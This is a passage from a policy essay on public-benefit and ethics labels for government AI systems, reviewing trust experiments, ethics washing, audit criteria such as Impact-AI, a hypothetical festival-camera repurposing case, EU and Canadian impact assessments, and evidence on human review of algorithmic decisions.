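Most public-benefit labels don't judge ethics. A few do, such as ITU's Impact Awards, but readers may not know the difference. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study on labels for AI models, one interviewee expected a label to create trust "because it's approved by professionals". Another wanted a central body so that not everyone could make up their own label. When an agency describes its own system as "fraud prevention", no outside professional has approved that description.

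The second premise is also mostly right. The hypothetical welfare office prevented fraud at both thresholds, but one threshold flagged five times as many honest people as the other. The consequences of a wrong flag also vary widely, from a short delay for many British claimants to large debts in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal.

A declared purpose can settle some questions about data and access, because EU data protection law requires an agency to collect personal data for specified purposes and forbids it to reuse the data in ways incompatible with them. A narrow purpose settles more. If police may use a camera only to look for twelve named missing children, they cannot choose whom to put on the watchlist. But an agency is bound by the purpose in its legal basis, which may be broader than the one in its publicity, as with Frontex's flights. Comparing the two texts is an easy first check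 on any label.

### Experiments on how people react

The ideal experiment would describe the same fraud score or police camera to all participants and add a public-benefit label for a random half. Nobody seems to have published that exact experiment, but several are quite similar.

The National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, released in September 2026, reports a survey of 1,435 U.S. adults about police cameras that record number plates. Accurate but one-sided messages moved policy preferences by 4.4 percentage points in one direction and 3.0 in the other. What police used the cameras for mattered far more. 88.3% of respondents accepted them for finding missing or abducted children, compared with 17.7% for monitoring protests. Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* notes that people opted in to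 the survey online, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole country.

A police department could exploit that 70-point gap by advertising the search for missing children, which 88% of respondents support, to win approval for cameras that can also record who parked near a demonstration. But support for that one use doesn't seem to have won respondents over to the cameras themselves, since 54.4% opposed having them in their own community.

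A description of benefits had more effect in Britain. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 people short accounts of how the state handles tax, welfare claims and bail. In some accounts human officials did the work, and in others AI did it with clear benefits. Some of the AI accounts added a paragraph about one of three risks: that the state would come to depend on the software, that people couldn't properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

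Reading about beneficial AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, which the researchers call a moderate increase, but it also made people feel they had less control over government decisions. When the text described risks as well as benefits, trust fell below the level for human officials, and between 65.6% and 70.5% of readers wanted less AI in government.

Wuttke and colleagues did not include a neutral description of AI, so the rise in trust combines the effect of using AI with the effect of praising it. Their more useful finding is that people liked the system until a single added paragraph mentioned its risks, and then changed their minds. This fits the idea that a label can mislead by omission, but counts against the idea that a label stops people from taking in bad news.

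In Belgium, ethical assurances had almost no effect on how trustworthy people found government AI projects. Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest ran two experiments, reported in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*. All participants read about three federal projects, for spotting road damage, picking out tax returns for fraud inspection, and tracking crowds through their phones, and read that independent experts had doubts about privacy. Some randomly assigned groups also read assurances. One, that the government must always use AI in the interest of citizens, is about as close to a public-benefit label as these experiments get. Others covered supervision by lawyers, a human in every decision, or checks for discrimination.

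In the two experiments, people who read an ethical promise had nearly the same level of trust as the control group. Existing attitudes, such as worry about privacy, predicted people's answers much better than which group they were in. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) also reports this result from the published 2023 study. But every group, including the control group, had read what the projects were good for. The experiments therefore show that an ethical promise adds little to a stated purpose, but they can't show how much the stated purpose itself affected trust.

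In the American number-plate survey, 57.5% of respondents said their support would increase if their police department adopted the safeguards they had chosen, most often independent audits. The Belgian results also cast doubt on this figure, because the Americans were predicting their own reactions, while the Belgians who read about actual safeguards hardly reacted.

An older American experiment found that who used a police AI tool affected public attitudes more than what the tool targeted. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 4,198 adults in late 2021 and early 2022. Half read that the tool would predict where crime would occur, and half that it would look for misconduct by officers. Average attitudes in the two groups were almost identical. Trust was 0.27 points higher on a five-point scale when the local sheriff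 ran the tool instead of the FBI. Telling some respondents that the agency lacked the resources and in-house expertise to use the tool fully made no difference to their attitudes.

That last result should worry anyone who relies on the public to spot problems, because a lack of expertise is something an inspector would look for. The British respondents did react to risks, but they had read paragraphs explaining what could go wrong, whereas someone who reads only "not enough in-house expertise" has to work that out.

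Some evidence supports critics of labels. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) cites a 2020 Japanese experiment by Aoki, in which people trusted government chatbots more when the authorities stated beneficial purposes such as faster replies. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) reports two experiments in which explaining a recommendation raised trust whatever the form of the explanation. People may have been responding to the effort to explain, in which case a poor explanation would earn an agency as much trust as a good one.

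However, chatbots and recommendations are milder than a fraud investigation, and studies of commercial certificates give mixed results. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews some studies that found labels had no effect on trust and others that found seals on shopping websites increased it.

### What the attitude surveys add

Surveys can help show whether people respond to a system's purpose or to the agency behind it, though they don't test labels. The Home Office commissioned a random-sample survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales in January 2025, reported in *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). It found that 64% supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. Respondents were also shown two similar scenes in which a police van scans the faces of passers-by. 91% found this acceptable when officers were looking for vulnerable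 people, and 88% did when they were looking for suspects.

Support was three points higher for the kinder purpose, but it varied far more with trust in the police, from 81% among people who trusted them completely to 30% among those who didn't trust them at all. Only a quarter of respondents had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use of the technology, so many were probably judging it by the questionnaire's description.

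People can also support a use of AI without trusting the institution to carry it out responsibly. In a January 2026 University of Reading survey of 1,001 people in England and Wales, almost 80% were comfortable with police using face recognition to search for people on watchlists, but only about 55% trusted the police to use it responsibly. *Citizen Consultation* (2025), an online survey of 10,114 people across the UK by CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, found that 61.3% were in favour of police using AI. According to Biometric Update's *UK citizens say the police should be using AI*, three-quarters of them wanted mandatory accountability processes first, and fewer than 20% thought there was enough accountability now.

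Wording and sampling may explain some of the support. When the innovation charity Nesta asked about AI in policing and criminal justice as a sector, 28% of respondents were in favour and 38% were against.

*Not Just Another Tool* (2024), from UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, is the best-known international survey on police AI. It covers 670 people on six continents, surveyed between November 2022 and June 2023. People who trusted their police were more likely to support police AI, and respondents were wary of predictive policing and real-time decisions. The sample is too small and spread out to represent any one country, so the link with trust is more useful than the percentages. The much larger British survey also shows this link.

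The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 40% of people in a 2024 survey thought using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes was good for users, while 25% thought it wasn't. Only 44% were confident that governments would use AI to assess benefit claims only when it was safe and trustworthy. In the OECD's 2025 survey, 43% expected government AI to provide better-tailored services, but only 35% expected it to treat people fairly. Another 35% expected none of the six good outcomes listed. People who already distinguish usefulness from fairness are unlikely to assume that a system labelled as useful is also fair.

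There is less evidence on border systems. Pickering and colleagues found that support in Britain and Japan declines as decisions become more complex or discretionary, and asylum decisions are both. In the American number-plate survey, the biggest political divide was over whether immigration agents might get the data, with very liberal and conservative respondents 71.6 points apart.

### The missing evidence on officials

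All these studies asked members of the public, who almost never audit a system. Direct evidence on officials, auditors, funders and journalists is missing. This gap is serious because a risk would go unexamined if these people were not curious about it.

An experiment could test fairly cheaply whether the label hides the risk. Researchers would give procurement officers the same file on a fraud-scoring system, with one planted flaw such as an untested error rate. Half the files would show a UN award on the front page. The researchers would record who noticed the flaw and who asked for more documents. If 60% of officers spotted the flaw without the award and 45% with it, about 170 officers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

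Until someone tests this directly, we have only indirect evidence, and it is mixed. Auditors look at systems with respectable purposes. The Queensland Audit Office (2025), which audits an Australian state, published a report on managing the ethical risks of AI, with a checklist for the people in charge of public bodies. Dutch auditors counted how many government systems were missing from the national register. Journalists have investigated fraud scores in at least three countries. But people hear about the systems that someone checked, so a system that escaped attention because of its label would not appear in this evidence.

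Publishing a labelled project can also make it easier to criticise, as happened with China Mobile's cameras. The label itself may attract critics who would have ignored an unnamed database.

### Recognising ethics washing

Critics sometimes call this "ethics washing", by analogy with greenwashing. *Digital ethicswashing* (Schultz, Conti and Seele, 2024) describes it as misleading communication that gives an impression of ethical AI without any substantive ethical theory, argument or application behind it. The term spread from 2019, when Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's panel on AI ethics guidelines, used it in harsh public criticism. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes cases in which ethics becomes a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. This description is easier to apply because outsiders can look for a constraint without proving that anyone meant to deceive.

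In a particular case, an investigator might ask:

- Did the ethical commitment ever change, delay or stop anything?
- Could the ethics committee get the documents it asked for?
- Did the agency publish results that made it look bad?
- Did it repeat a claim after learning that the evidence didn't support it?

Amsterdam does well on these questions because it ended its project after a disappointing pilot and let reporters see the results. ITU's 2024 foreword praised qualities that the judges hadn't scored, but a hopeful sentence there is poor evidence of a strategy. CNAF, the French family-benefits agency, is harder to judge because it has an ethics committee but keeps the code of its current score secret. The committee is a constraint if its advice changes how CNAF selects files, but the charge will look fair if CNAF only cites the committee in its defence.

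Accusing agencies of ethics-washing can become a reflex. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, describes the opposite mistake of dismissing ethics altogether because some organisations abuse it. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, argues that criticising AI can obscure people's own responsibility for the values it embodies. For a state fraud score, those people include voters who reward politicians for being tough on claimants. If voters want harsh enforcement, an agency has little need to distract them from it with a label.

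### Other reasons why harm goes uncorrected

Voters' appetite for enforcement is one of several rival explanations for missed harm. Each predicts something different from a label effect.

| Explanation | A case that fits | What would favour it over a label effect |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | SyRI, whose risk model the Dutch state withheld | Critics find problems soon after documents come out, while the label stays the same |
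| Legal exemption | Police and border systems in the closed part of the EU register | The same product, with the same label, gets fewer checks at an exempt agency |
| Too few technical staff | Supervisory authorities without the skills to monitor state AI | Reviewers who have engineers find flaws in labelled and unlabelled systems alike |
| Political demand for enforcement | Robodebt, which the Australian government promised would save large sums | Enforcement tools get light checks with or without a label, while labelled health tools get thorough ones |

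Britain comes closest to a natural test of the effect of secrecy. The Department for Work and Pensions justified its advances model as a protection for public money both before and after the Public Law Project obtained the fairness figures. Although this label did not change, campaigners criticised the disparities in detail once they had the figures, because the lack of figures had been holding them back.

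Finding Robodebt's averaging error did not require an engineer, so political demand explains that failure better than a shortage of experts or the scheme's name does.

In Sweden, government inspectors looked beyond the declared purpose of the social insurance agency's algorithm and found unequal treatment, but they couldn't make the agency stop using it. The label is a poor explanation for the algorithm's continued use, since better scrutiny would only have produced another report for the agency to dismiss.

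Legal exemptions are harder to separate from labels because some, such as the EU AI Act's exclusion for national security, depend on a system's declared purpose. In these cases, the law reduces checking on the basis of an official description. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing how many tests similar exempt and non-exempt products went through.

A purely psychological label effect is most plausible when readers have little besides the label to go on. An official looking for something to buy among the 267 entries in ITU's 2026 interim report sees the UN's name next to a policing tool. The law does not stop the official from asking the supplier how often the tool is wrong, and no voter is demanding a purchase. If such officials ask fewer questions than colleagues who found the same product in a sales catalogue, the label is the most likely reason.

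## Criteria for a public-interest claim

An official who finds a policing tool on a UN list of good projects needs questions to ask the supplier. Researchers, UN bodies and campaigners have written several sets, most of which cover accuracy, bias and privacy. They differ on whether the agency must consider not using AI, and on whether anyone must consider how a later government could use the system.

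### Five criteria from public-interest theory

Theresa Züger and Hadi Asghari turned theories of the public interest into conditions for software in *AI for the Public* (2023). The German research ministry funded Züger's project from 2020 to 2024, and according to Züger's *Abschlussbericht "Public Interest AI"*, its goal was a concept of the common good that people could apply in practice. Züger and colleagues restate the five criteria:

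1. **Public justification.** The owners explain in public why they use AI, why this solution serves a public interest, and why it outperforms the alternatives.
2. **Equity.** The system doesn't discriminate, and it also promotes equality, both through its purpose and in its design.
3. **Deliberation and participation.** Users can see how the system works, and the people it affects can influence its design and governance in a meaningful way.
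4. **Technical safeguards.** The owners meet standards for data quality, accuracy, privacy and the security of the infrastructure.
5. **Openness to validation.** Third parties can check whether the system does what its owners intend.

The first criterion is much harder to meet than it looks. Britain's benefits ministry can state the purpose of its advances model in one sentence, but to justify the model publicly, it would also have to show that the model does better than the ministry's other controls.

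Equity could be the most controversial criterion. A strict reading excludes most enforcement software, because a fraud score that treats every nationality alike still does nothing to promote equality. A ministry could reasonably answer that catching fraud keeps money available for poor claimants, but it would need to show how much money the software recovers and from whom.

Züger and Asghari applied the criteria to SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, and to Project Connect, a UNICEF project that maps the world's schools. SyRI fails the criterion of openness to validation, whatever one thinks of its aim, because its risk model was secret.

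### Seven factors from existing projects

Luciano Floridi, Josh Cowls, Thomas King and colleagues started from practice instead. In *How to Design AI for Social Good* (2020), they drew on 27 projects and named seven factors:

1. **Falsifiability and incremental deployment.** Designers state requirements that a test could show to be unmet, then test them in small steps from the laboratory to the outside world.
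2. **Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors.** People can't easily game the inputs, and the system doesn't act on signs that merely happen to accompany a problem.
3. **Receiver-contextualised intervention.** Designers consult the people who will receive the system's advice or warnings, and those people may ignore or change them.
4. **Receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes.** Explanations suit their audience, and people can find out what the system is for.
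5. **Privacy protection and data subject consent.** Designers respect the level of consent that people gave for the use of their data.
6. **Situational fairness.** Designers remove details, and stand-ins for them, that have no bearing on the outcome, unless they need them for inclusion or safety.
7. **Human-friendly semanticisation.** Software leaves people free to decide what things mean to them. A program might remind a carer about a patient's pills, for example, without taking over the conversation.

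These factors fit projects whose users can opt out, but hardly any state system that checks people relies on their consent. A claimant can't ignore a fraud investigation the way a farmer can ignore an app's advice on when to plant. For systems that check people, the third and fifth factors need a substitute, and the obvious one is to give those people a say in the design.

The second factor also conflicts with Züger and Asghari's fifth criterion, because publishing the details of a fraud score helps outsiders validate it but also helps people who commit fraud avoid detection. The conflict is smaller than agencies suggest, because an outside auditor can examine a model without publishing it.

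### How an Impact-AI audit works

A project's owners can easily claim that it meets either list of criteria. Under the Impact-AI method, which Züger and colleagues published in January 2026, outsiders check whether such claims are true. Züger and colleagues developed the method over about eight months with Greenpeace and Economy for the Common Good, a group that audits companies' contribution to society, and first tested it on a project at their own institute.

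The auditors only examine systems already in use, and only if the owners agree. An audit has three phases.

To prepare, the auditors read what the project has published and request its funding details, earlier audits and technical documentation. They also talk to independent experts on the subject, then adapt the questions to the project.

There are at least four interviews, which together cover 68 topics and 218 questions. An organisational lead answers the questions in the first two, and a technical lead answers the rest.

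- *Governance.* The auditors ask what the project is for, who decides, and why it uses AI. They also ask for its theory of change, an explanation of how the work is supposed to lead to the result. For a fraud score, this might be that the software flags a claim, a caseworker finds an overpayment, and the office recovers more than the checks cost. An auditor can then ask for evidence of each step.
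- *Effects of the project.* This interview covers complaints, consultation, possible harm, working conditions, environmental impact and funding.
- *Model and data.* The technical lead explains how the team collected its data, whether people consented, how it chose any threshold, and how performance varies.
- *Effects of the system.* Questions cover discrimination, privacy, security, energy use, and what else people could do with the model and the data.

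The auditors sort the answers under 32 criteria in six groups: governance; transparency and participation; model and data; and the social, environmental and economic sides of sustainability. They rate each criterion on a five-step colour scale from green to red. One criterion is whether convincing evidence shows that the project achieved its intended outcomes. Few public-benefit labels require such evidence.

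The method is weak for state systems because all four core interviews are with the project's own staff, and the auditors speak to users or affected people only where they think it necessary. In an audit of a fraud score, claimants would know things the technical lead doesn't, such as how long it takes to get back a wrongly stopped payment.

### The first audits, and why there is no label

Döbereiner's interview with Züger, *The image of AI as a tool is far too simple*, describes the first two audits, both of projects by established NGOs. One project was about fighting disinformation and the other about how people form political opinions. The auditors learned that they needed to ask some different questions even when projects had similar aims.

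The method has changed since January. HIIG's *Impact AI* describes a version with seven steps and 25 criteria, and presents Full Fact AI as the first case study. Fact-checkers use this software to monitor the media and find claims worth checking. A person then judges whether each claim is true. The published assessment covers the project's strengths, possible improvements and recommendations. HIIG plans 15 case studies in all, about three a year.

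None of this tests the method on the hardest cases, because Full Fact AI can't stop anyone's income or lead to an arrest. Participation is voluntary, and HIIG's *Call for Projects* for 2027 invites NGOs, companies and research institutions. A ministry with a flawed fraud-scoring system would have little reason to apply even if HIIG invited it.

Züger and colleagues don't award a label to projects that do well in an audit, because they see the public interest as a guiding idea that an auditor can't certify. HIIG similarly says of its advisory council of 11 experts that judging sustainability and the public interest depends on informed discussion among people with different perspectives. The audits also don't check legal compliance, though a reader could easily assume that a seal guaranteed it.

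The Forum on Information and Democracy (2024) proposes a label for public-interest AI. Developers would first assess themselves, partly to learn. An independent body, accredited under the international standard for organisations that certify products, would then decide whether to award the label. The proposal also calls for monitoring, enforcement and independent funding, so the label would be much stricter than existing ones.

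A busy buyer would probably prefer a single label, since 25 coloured ratings won't fit on the front of a brochure. Refusing to issue one also leaves buyers with only weaker labels. But a label covers the system as the inspector saw it. If the owner later changes the system's purpose, the label will mislead people unless it lapses automatically, and a buyer can't tell from a logo which purpose the inspector considered.

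### Three tools for public bodies

UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, published in 2023, is for public bodies buying AI. Officials first describe the project and its governance, and explain why AI is a proportionate way to reach the goal. They then work through principles such as safety, fairness, privacy, human oversight and accountability, and record what could go wrong under each. The principles come from a recommendation that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021, which also says that governments shouldn't use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The method is general, and each country has to adapt it to its own laws.

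UNICRI and INTERPOL wrote their *Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement* (2023) for police forces. It is built on five principles: lawfulness, minimising harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance. Lawfulness includes necessity and proportionality, so a force that uses the toolkit properly considers much the same questions as it would face in court. A risk questionnaire lists things that could go wrong, and officers rate how likely and how serious each one would be. Because the force assesses itself, the quality of the result depends on its willingness to consider how the system could fail.

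The choice of rating scale also matters. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advice note for EU-funded researchers, sets out a method for assessing the impact on people's rights. Assessors rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). They use no numerical scores and don't average across rights, so good marks for data security can't hide a serious threat to the right to asylum.

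The third tool is the transparency template by Nayyar and colleagues, which Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, hosts. Officials can fill it in, and so can journalists or campaigners working from public documents. It has 50 fields in 14 categories, and 32 of the fields count as core. They include:

- the officially stated purpose, and how much of the decision a person makes;
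- the name of the official who approved the system;
- whether the agency consulted the public or the communities affected;
- the supplier, the contract's value, and the government's right to audit the supplier;
- how long the agency keeps personal data;
- wrongful exclusions and other incidents that affected people's rights;
- how someone can challenge a decision.

Anyone without direct evidence should answer "unclear" instead of guessing, and the last field lists what remains undisclosed. The template is therefore useful even when an agency won't cooperate, because a page of "unclear" answers is informative. When the network tried the template on cases its members knew, they found little assessment before deployment, weak complaint procedures, and too little information about data retention and tests for bias.

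### What each test covers

"Partly" in this table means that a test raises the matter under a broader heading, such as privacy or human oversight, without clearly requiring a specific answer.

| Does it cover... | Züger and Asghari | Floridi and colleagues | Impact-AI | UNICRI and INTERPOL | UNESCO | Transparency template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to AI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
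| Error rates by group | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Later uses | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Data sharing | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Affected people's consent or voice | Voice | Both | Both | Mainly redress | Voice | Voice |
| A way to stop | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

With 218 questions, Impact-AI has the widest coverage, but it mostly encourages data sharing. Its auditors count sharing a model or dataset in a project's favour because reuse saves resources, then check whether the owners considered harmful uses. This approach makes sense for a map of peatlands but very little sense for a database of faces.

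The transparency template has surprising gaps, given how much its fields cover. Nayyar and colleagues wanted to add performance figures for different population groups, but none of the final 50 fields requires them. These figures may have been cut when reviewers asked for a shorter form. The template also has a field for the databases that supply data to a system, but none for the agencies that receive data from it.

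The last row has the least support. Floridi and colleagues come closest, because they require a project to pass a test before it expands, and a project can fail that test. A public agency should also have to state, before it starts, what result would make it end the system and who has the power to end it. Amsterdam stopped its welfare model after a disappointing pilot, but the officials who ran Robodebt had no agreed point at which to admit that it wasn't working.

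### Festival cameras that end up looking for migrants

A hypothetical city holds a music festival for 80,000 people in a park. After a near-crush at the main gate, the city buys 60 cameras with software that estimates crowd density and warns stewards when an area fills up. The city lists the system as "crowd safety", and nobody objects.

The supplier's standard package records video sharp enough to recognise faces and keeps it for 90 days. It also includes a face-matching module, which the city leaves switched off. The contract allows the city to share footage with "security partners". Two years later, the immigration service asks the city to turn the module on and compare visitors with photographs of people ordered to leave the country.

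Many of the criteria would have given the cameras good marks, and rightly. The estimates are accurate, anyone can validate them by counting heads in a picture, and software that measures density treats everybody alike. Five questions could have caught the problem before the city signed:

| Question | Honest answer at the time | What the city could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this better than the alternatives? (Züger and Asghari) | Gate counters miss crushes inside the park, but low-resolution cameras would catch them | Buy cameras that can't make out a face |
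| Could others adapt it for mass surveillance, and what would prevent that? (Impact-AI) | Yes, by turning on the module, and nothing would prevent it | Leave the module out of the contract |
| How long do you keep personal data? (transparency template) | 90 days, though a crowding alert is useless after a few minutes | Delete the video within a day |
| Did affected people change anything? (Impact-AI) | Festival-goers filled in an online survey | Invite groups that work with migrants |
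| How will the project stay true to its goals under new owners? (Impact-AI) | Nobody has thought about it | Require a new public decision for any new purpose |

The question about surveillance is the most direct, because the official has to answer yes. The question about alternatives only works if the official also considers other designs. An official who writes "we considered using more stewards" has considered an alternative to AI but missed the cheaper, blurrier camera. Consultation might not have helped either, since few people with a removal order would come to a town hall meeting to explain how the cameras could hurt them.

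The changes could make crimes harder to investigate. If somebody is assaulted at the festival, blurred video won't identify the attacker, and video deleted after a day may be gone before the victim reports the assault. The city could reasonably decide to keep sharper pictures for that reason, but it would then have to defend them openly as a crime-fighting measure to people who had so far heard only about preventing crowd crushes.

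An overall score would have hidden all this. If an assessor gave the cameras five out of five on 23 criteria and one out of five on the two about later use, the average would be 4.7. The system's worst feature would have lowered the average by about a third of a point, which is a good argument for Mantelero's refusal to average.

Probably nobody would have consulted the police toolkit until late, because a city events office has no reason to open a manual for police forces. If the immigration service used the toolkit when making its request, the service would have to show that scanning the crowd was necessary to find the people it wanted. It would also have to count false alerts, which didn't matter when the software only measured crowd density. Testers found that London's software gave one false alert per 6,000 faces with a long watchlist. At that rate, scanning 80,000 visitors once would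 produce about 13. Some visitors without papers would stay away, or hesitate to approach a steward in an emergency, which would make the festival less safe.

Catching the change in advance doesn't prevent it. A later council could buy new cameras, or parliament could order the city to hand over its video. But the immigration service would be asking for something that didn't exist yet, and the city would have to debate it in public before it had the equipment.

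### Form-filling, staged consultation and blocked projects

Critics of such criteria say that officials will learn to satisfy them only on paper, and there is evidence for this. ITU's judges accepted an entry from China Mobile that claimed a health goal but never otherwise mentioned health, and South Wales Police assumed in its data protection assessment that it wasn't infringing anyone's privacy. Longer questionnaires may make this worse, because agencies will give a 218-question form to consultants who have answered it before.

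Some designs make bluffing harder. Nayyar and colleagues want answers backed by links to documents such as the contract, the audit and the impact assessment. The Impact-AI auditors interview people and can ask follow-up questions that a consultant can't anticipate when drafting the text. Even a bad written answer has some value. The Court of Appeal counted the South Wales force's assessment against the force, which it couldn't have done if the force had written nothing.

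Participation is easier to fake than paperwork. An agency can invite friendly groups, hold the meeting after signing the contract, and report that it consulted, and the template's consultation field would record a yes. Sherry Arnstein described this problem in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), an essay on American city planning. Her ladder runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put consultation about halfway up because people who give their views have no assurance that anyone will act on them.

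When an agency says it consulted affected people, the best reply is to ask what changed as a result. The Impact-AI interview includes a request for an example of how affected people's views influenced the work. An agency that held a real consultation can usually name something, such as a threshold it raised or a data source it dropped. An agency can invent an example, but the people who attended the consultation can contradict it.

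Consultation can be staged, and some people have interests that the agency exists to oppose. Police won't let suspects design a watchlist, but they can consult the residents whose faces the cameras will scan, most of whom are not suspects. Similarly, a welfare office can consult claimants, nearly all of whom are honest.

The most serious objection to strict tests is that they will stop useful systems, or delay them while people suffer from the old way of doing things. A small clinic that wants to use a phone to detect malaria parasites lacks the resources for a theory of change and four long interviews. Auditing every system also looks infeasible, since at three audits a year HIIG would need more than 500 years to cover the roughly 1,700 entries in the 2024 US federal inventory.

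Some systems need closer examination than others. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector* proposes a two-stage procedure. A short set of questions first shows whether a system needs more transparency, and the authority has to write a full report only if it does. A malaria test would need good evidence of accuracy and little else, while a fraud score would require a full report.

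The short stage should establish what the system could do with a different list or a different user, how long it keeps data on identifiable people, and whether those people can refuse. An official could answer these questions from the supplier's specification in an afternoon. If the stage instead sorts systems by their declared purpose, the festival cameras will pass as a safety measure, and nobody will reach the questions that would have flagged them.

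Strict tests also don't have to end in a ban. In the festival case, the city still gets its crowd warnings from cheaper cameras. Under Floridi and colleagues' incremental deployment, an agency can similarly start with one gate or one benefit office and expand if the results hold up. Some good projects would still be dropped because nobody had time for the paperwork. That loss is harder to see than a wrongful arrest, so an agency that drops a project because of an assessment should publish that decision too.

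## Oversight after the claim is made

Few overseers can, on their own, examine a system, stop it, correct records and award compensation. In 2018, Swedish inspectors found unequal treatment in the social insurance agency's risk model but could not stop the model. A parent the agency wrongly investigated in 2021 also needed someone who could correct the record or award compensation.

### Assessments before use

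From December 2027, most public bodies in the EU will have to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Private companies that provide public services will have the same duty. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment must describe:

1. how the agency will use the system, in line with its intended purpose;
2. for how long and how often;
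3. which groups of people it is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to them;
5. how people will oversee it;
6. what the agency will do if the harm happens, including how it will handle complaints.

The list doesn't require evidence that the system works or that a less intrusive method would be inadequate. A welfare office could honestly address all six points for a fraud-scoring system that loses money. The first point also ties the assessment to the system's intended purpose, so an official who describes cameras as a crowd-safety measure has little reason to mention a face-matching module that is switched off.

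The agency must send its results to the national regulator, but it doesn't need the regulator's approval to start using the system. In similar cases it can reuse an earlier assessment or the supplier's. Outsiders can read a summary in the EU register unless the system belongs to the police or border authorities. Consultation is optional. According to a recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* page, public bodies "could" involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society.

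Since April 2020, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The assessment is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it. The risk answers produce a percentage, which puts the system on one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Expected effect on people | Main extra duties |
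|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, and brief | Few |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, and probably reversible | Notice in plain language and an expert review |
| III | 51–75% | High, and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision, and the department's top official approves the system |
| IV | Over 75% | Very high, and irreversible | A person makes the final decision, and a cabinet committee approves the system |

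A department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk gets 15% off its system's score. A system that scored 55% would drop from level III to level II, and the department could let it decide cases without a person. The discount rewards good preparation, but it removes the requirement for a person because officials gave good answers about other safeguards.

By April 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University had counted 303 automated tools in the federal government, but departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. The directive doesn't cover every tool on the list, so some of the gap is legitimate, though outsiders can't easily tell how much.

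The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It covers public authorities and companies that act for them, but leaves out national security. Governments that join must assess risks, offer remedies and consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights. The treaty takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. Its parties will meet to discuss how they apply it, but people harmed by an AI system can't bring cases to them.

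The Council's assessment method, HUDERIA, is non-binding guidance. It has four parts: an analysis of the context, consultation with the people affected, a rating of the possible harms, and a plan to reduce them. The first part includes considering whether AI suits the problem at all, which makes it a better starting point than the EU's list.

### Whether human review catches errors

Agencies often answer worries about a system by promising that a person makes the final decision, but that person seldom has everything they need. At a July 2026 session recorded in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said the person needs authority, competence, time, independence, and the power to alter or even stop the system.

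In 2014, Poland began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. It is more likely that clerks had little time, and that some feared having to justify a change to their superiors, than that the software was right nearly every time. Poland dropped the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis.

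London's early trials of live facial recognition give a clearer measure, because officers could learn whether a match was correct after stopping someone. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six trials and analysed 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 alerts and believed 26. They stopped 22 of the people in the alerts they believed, and 14 of those, almost two-thirds, were the wrong person. The software has improved enormously since then, but that doesn't show how well officers judge its alerts.

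Experiments have produced mixed evidence on why people accept bad advice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three in the Netherlands, with 2,854 participants in all, and found no sign that people defer to software more than to a human expert. In the second, participants followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from software or a person. The researchers did not find this pattern in the third, which tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare-benefits scandal. They think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

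In an experiment published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from software. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory program as one designed to be fair.

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault made the software show wrong risk scores for some calls. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. These staff could check the score against the caller's allegations and the family's records, unlike the Dutch tax officials who received a flag without a reason.

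Ben Green, who criticised the vagueness of "social good", also wrote the best-known attack on rules that require human oversight, a 2022 article reviewing 41 such policies. He argues that governments allow risky algorithms on condition that a person supervises them, but that people mostly can't do this well. In his view, the requirement therefore makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts the blame to a caseworker when something goes wrong. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that its proposed oversight works. A democratic body would then approve or reject the plan.

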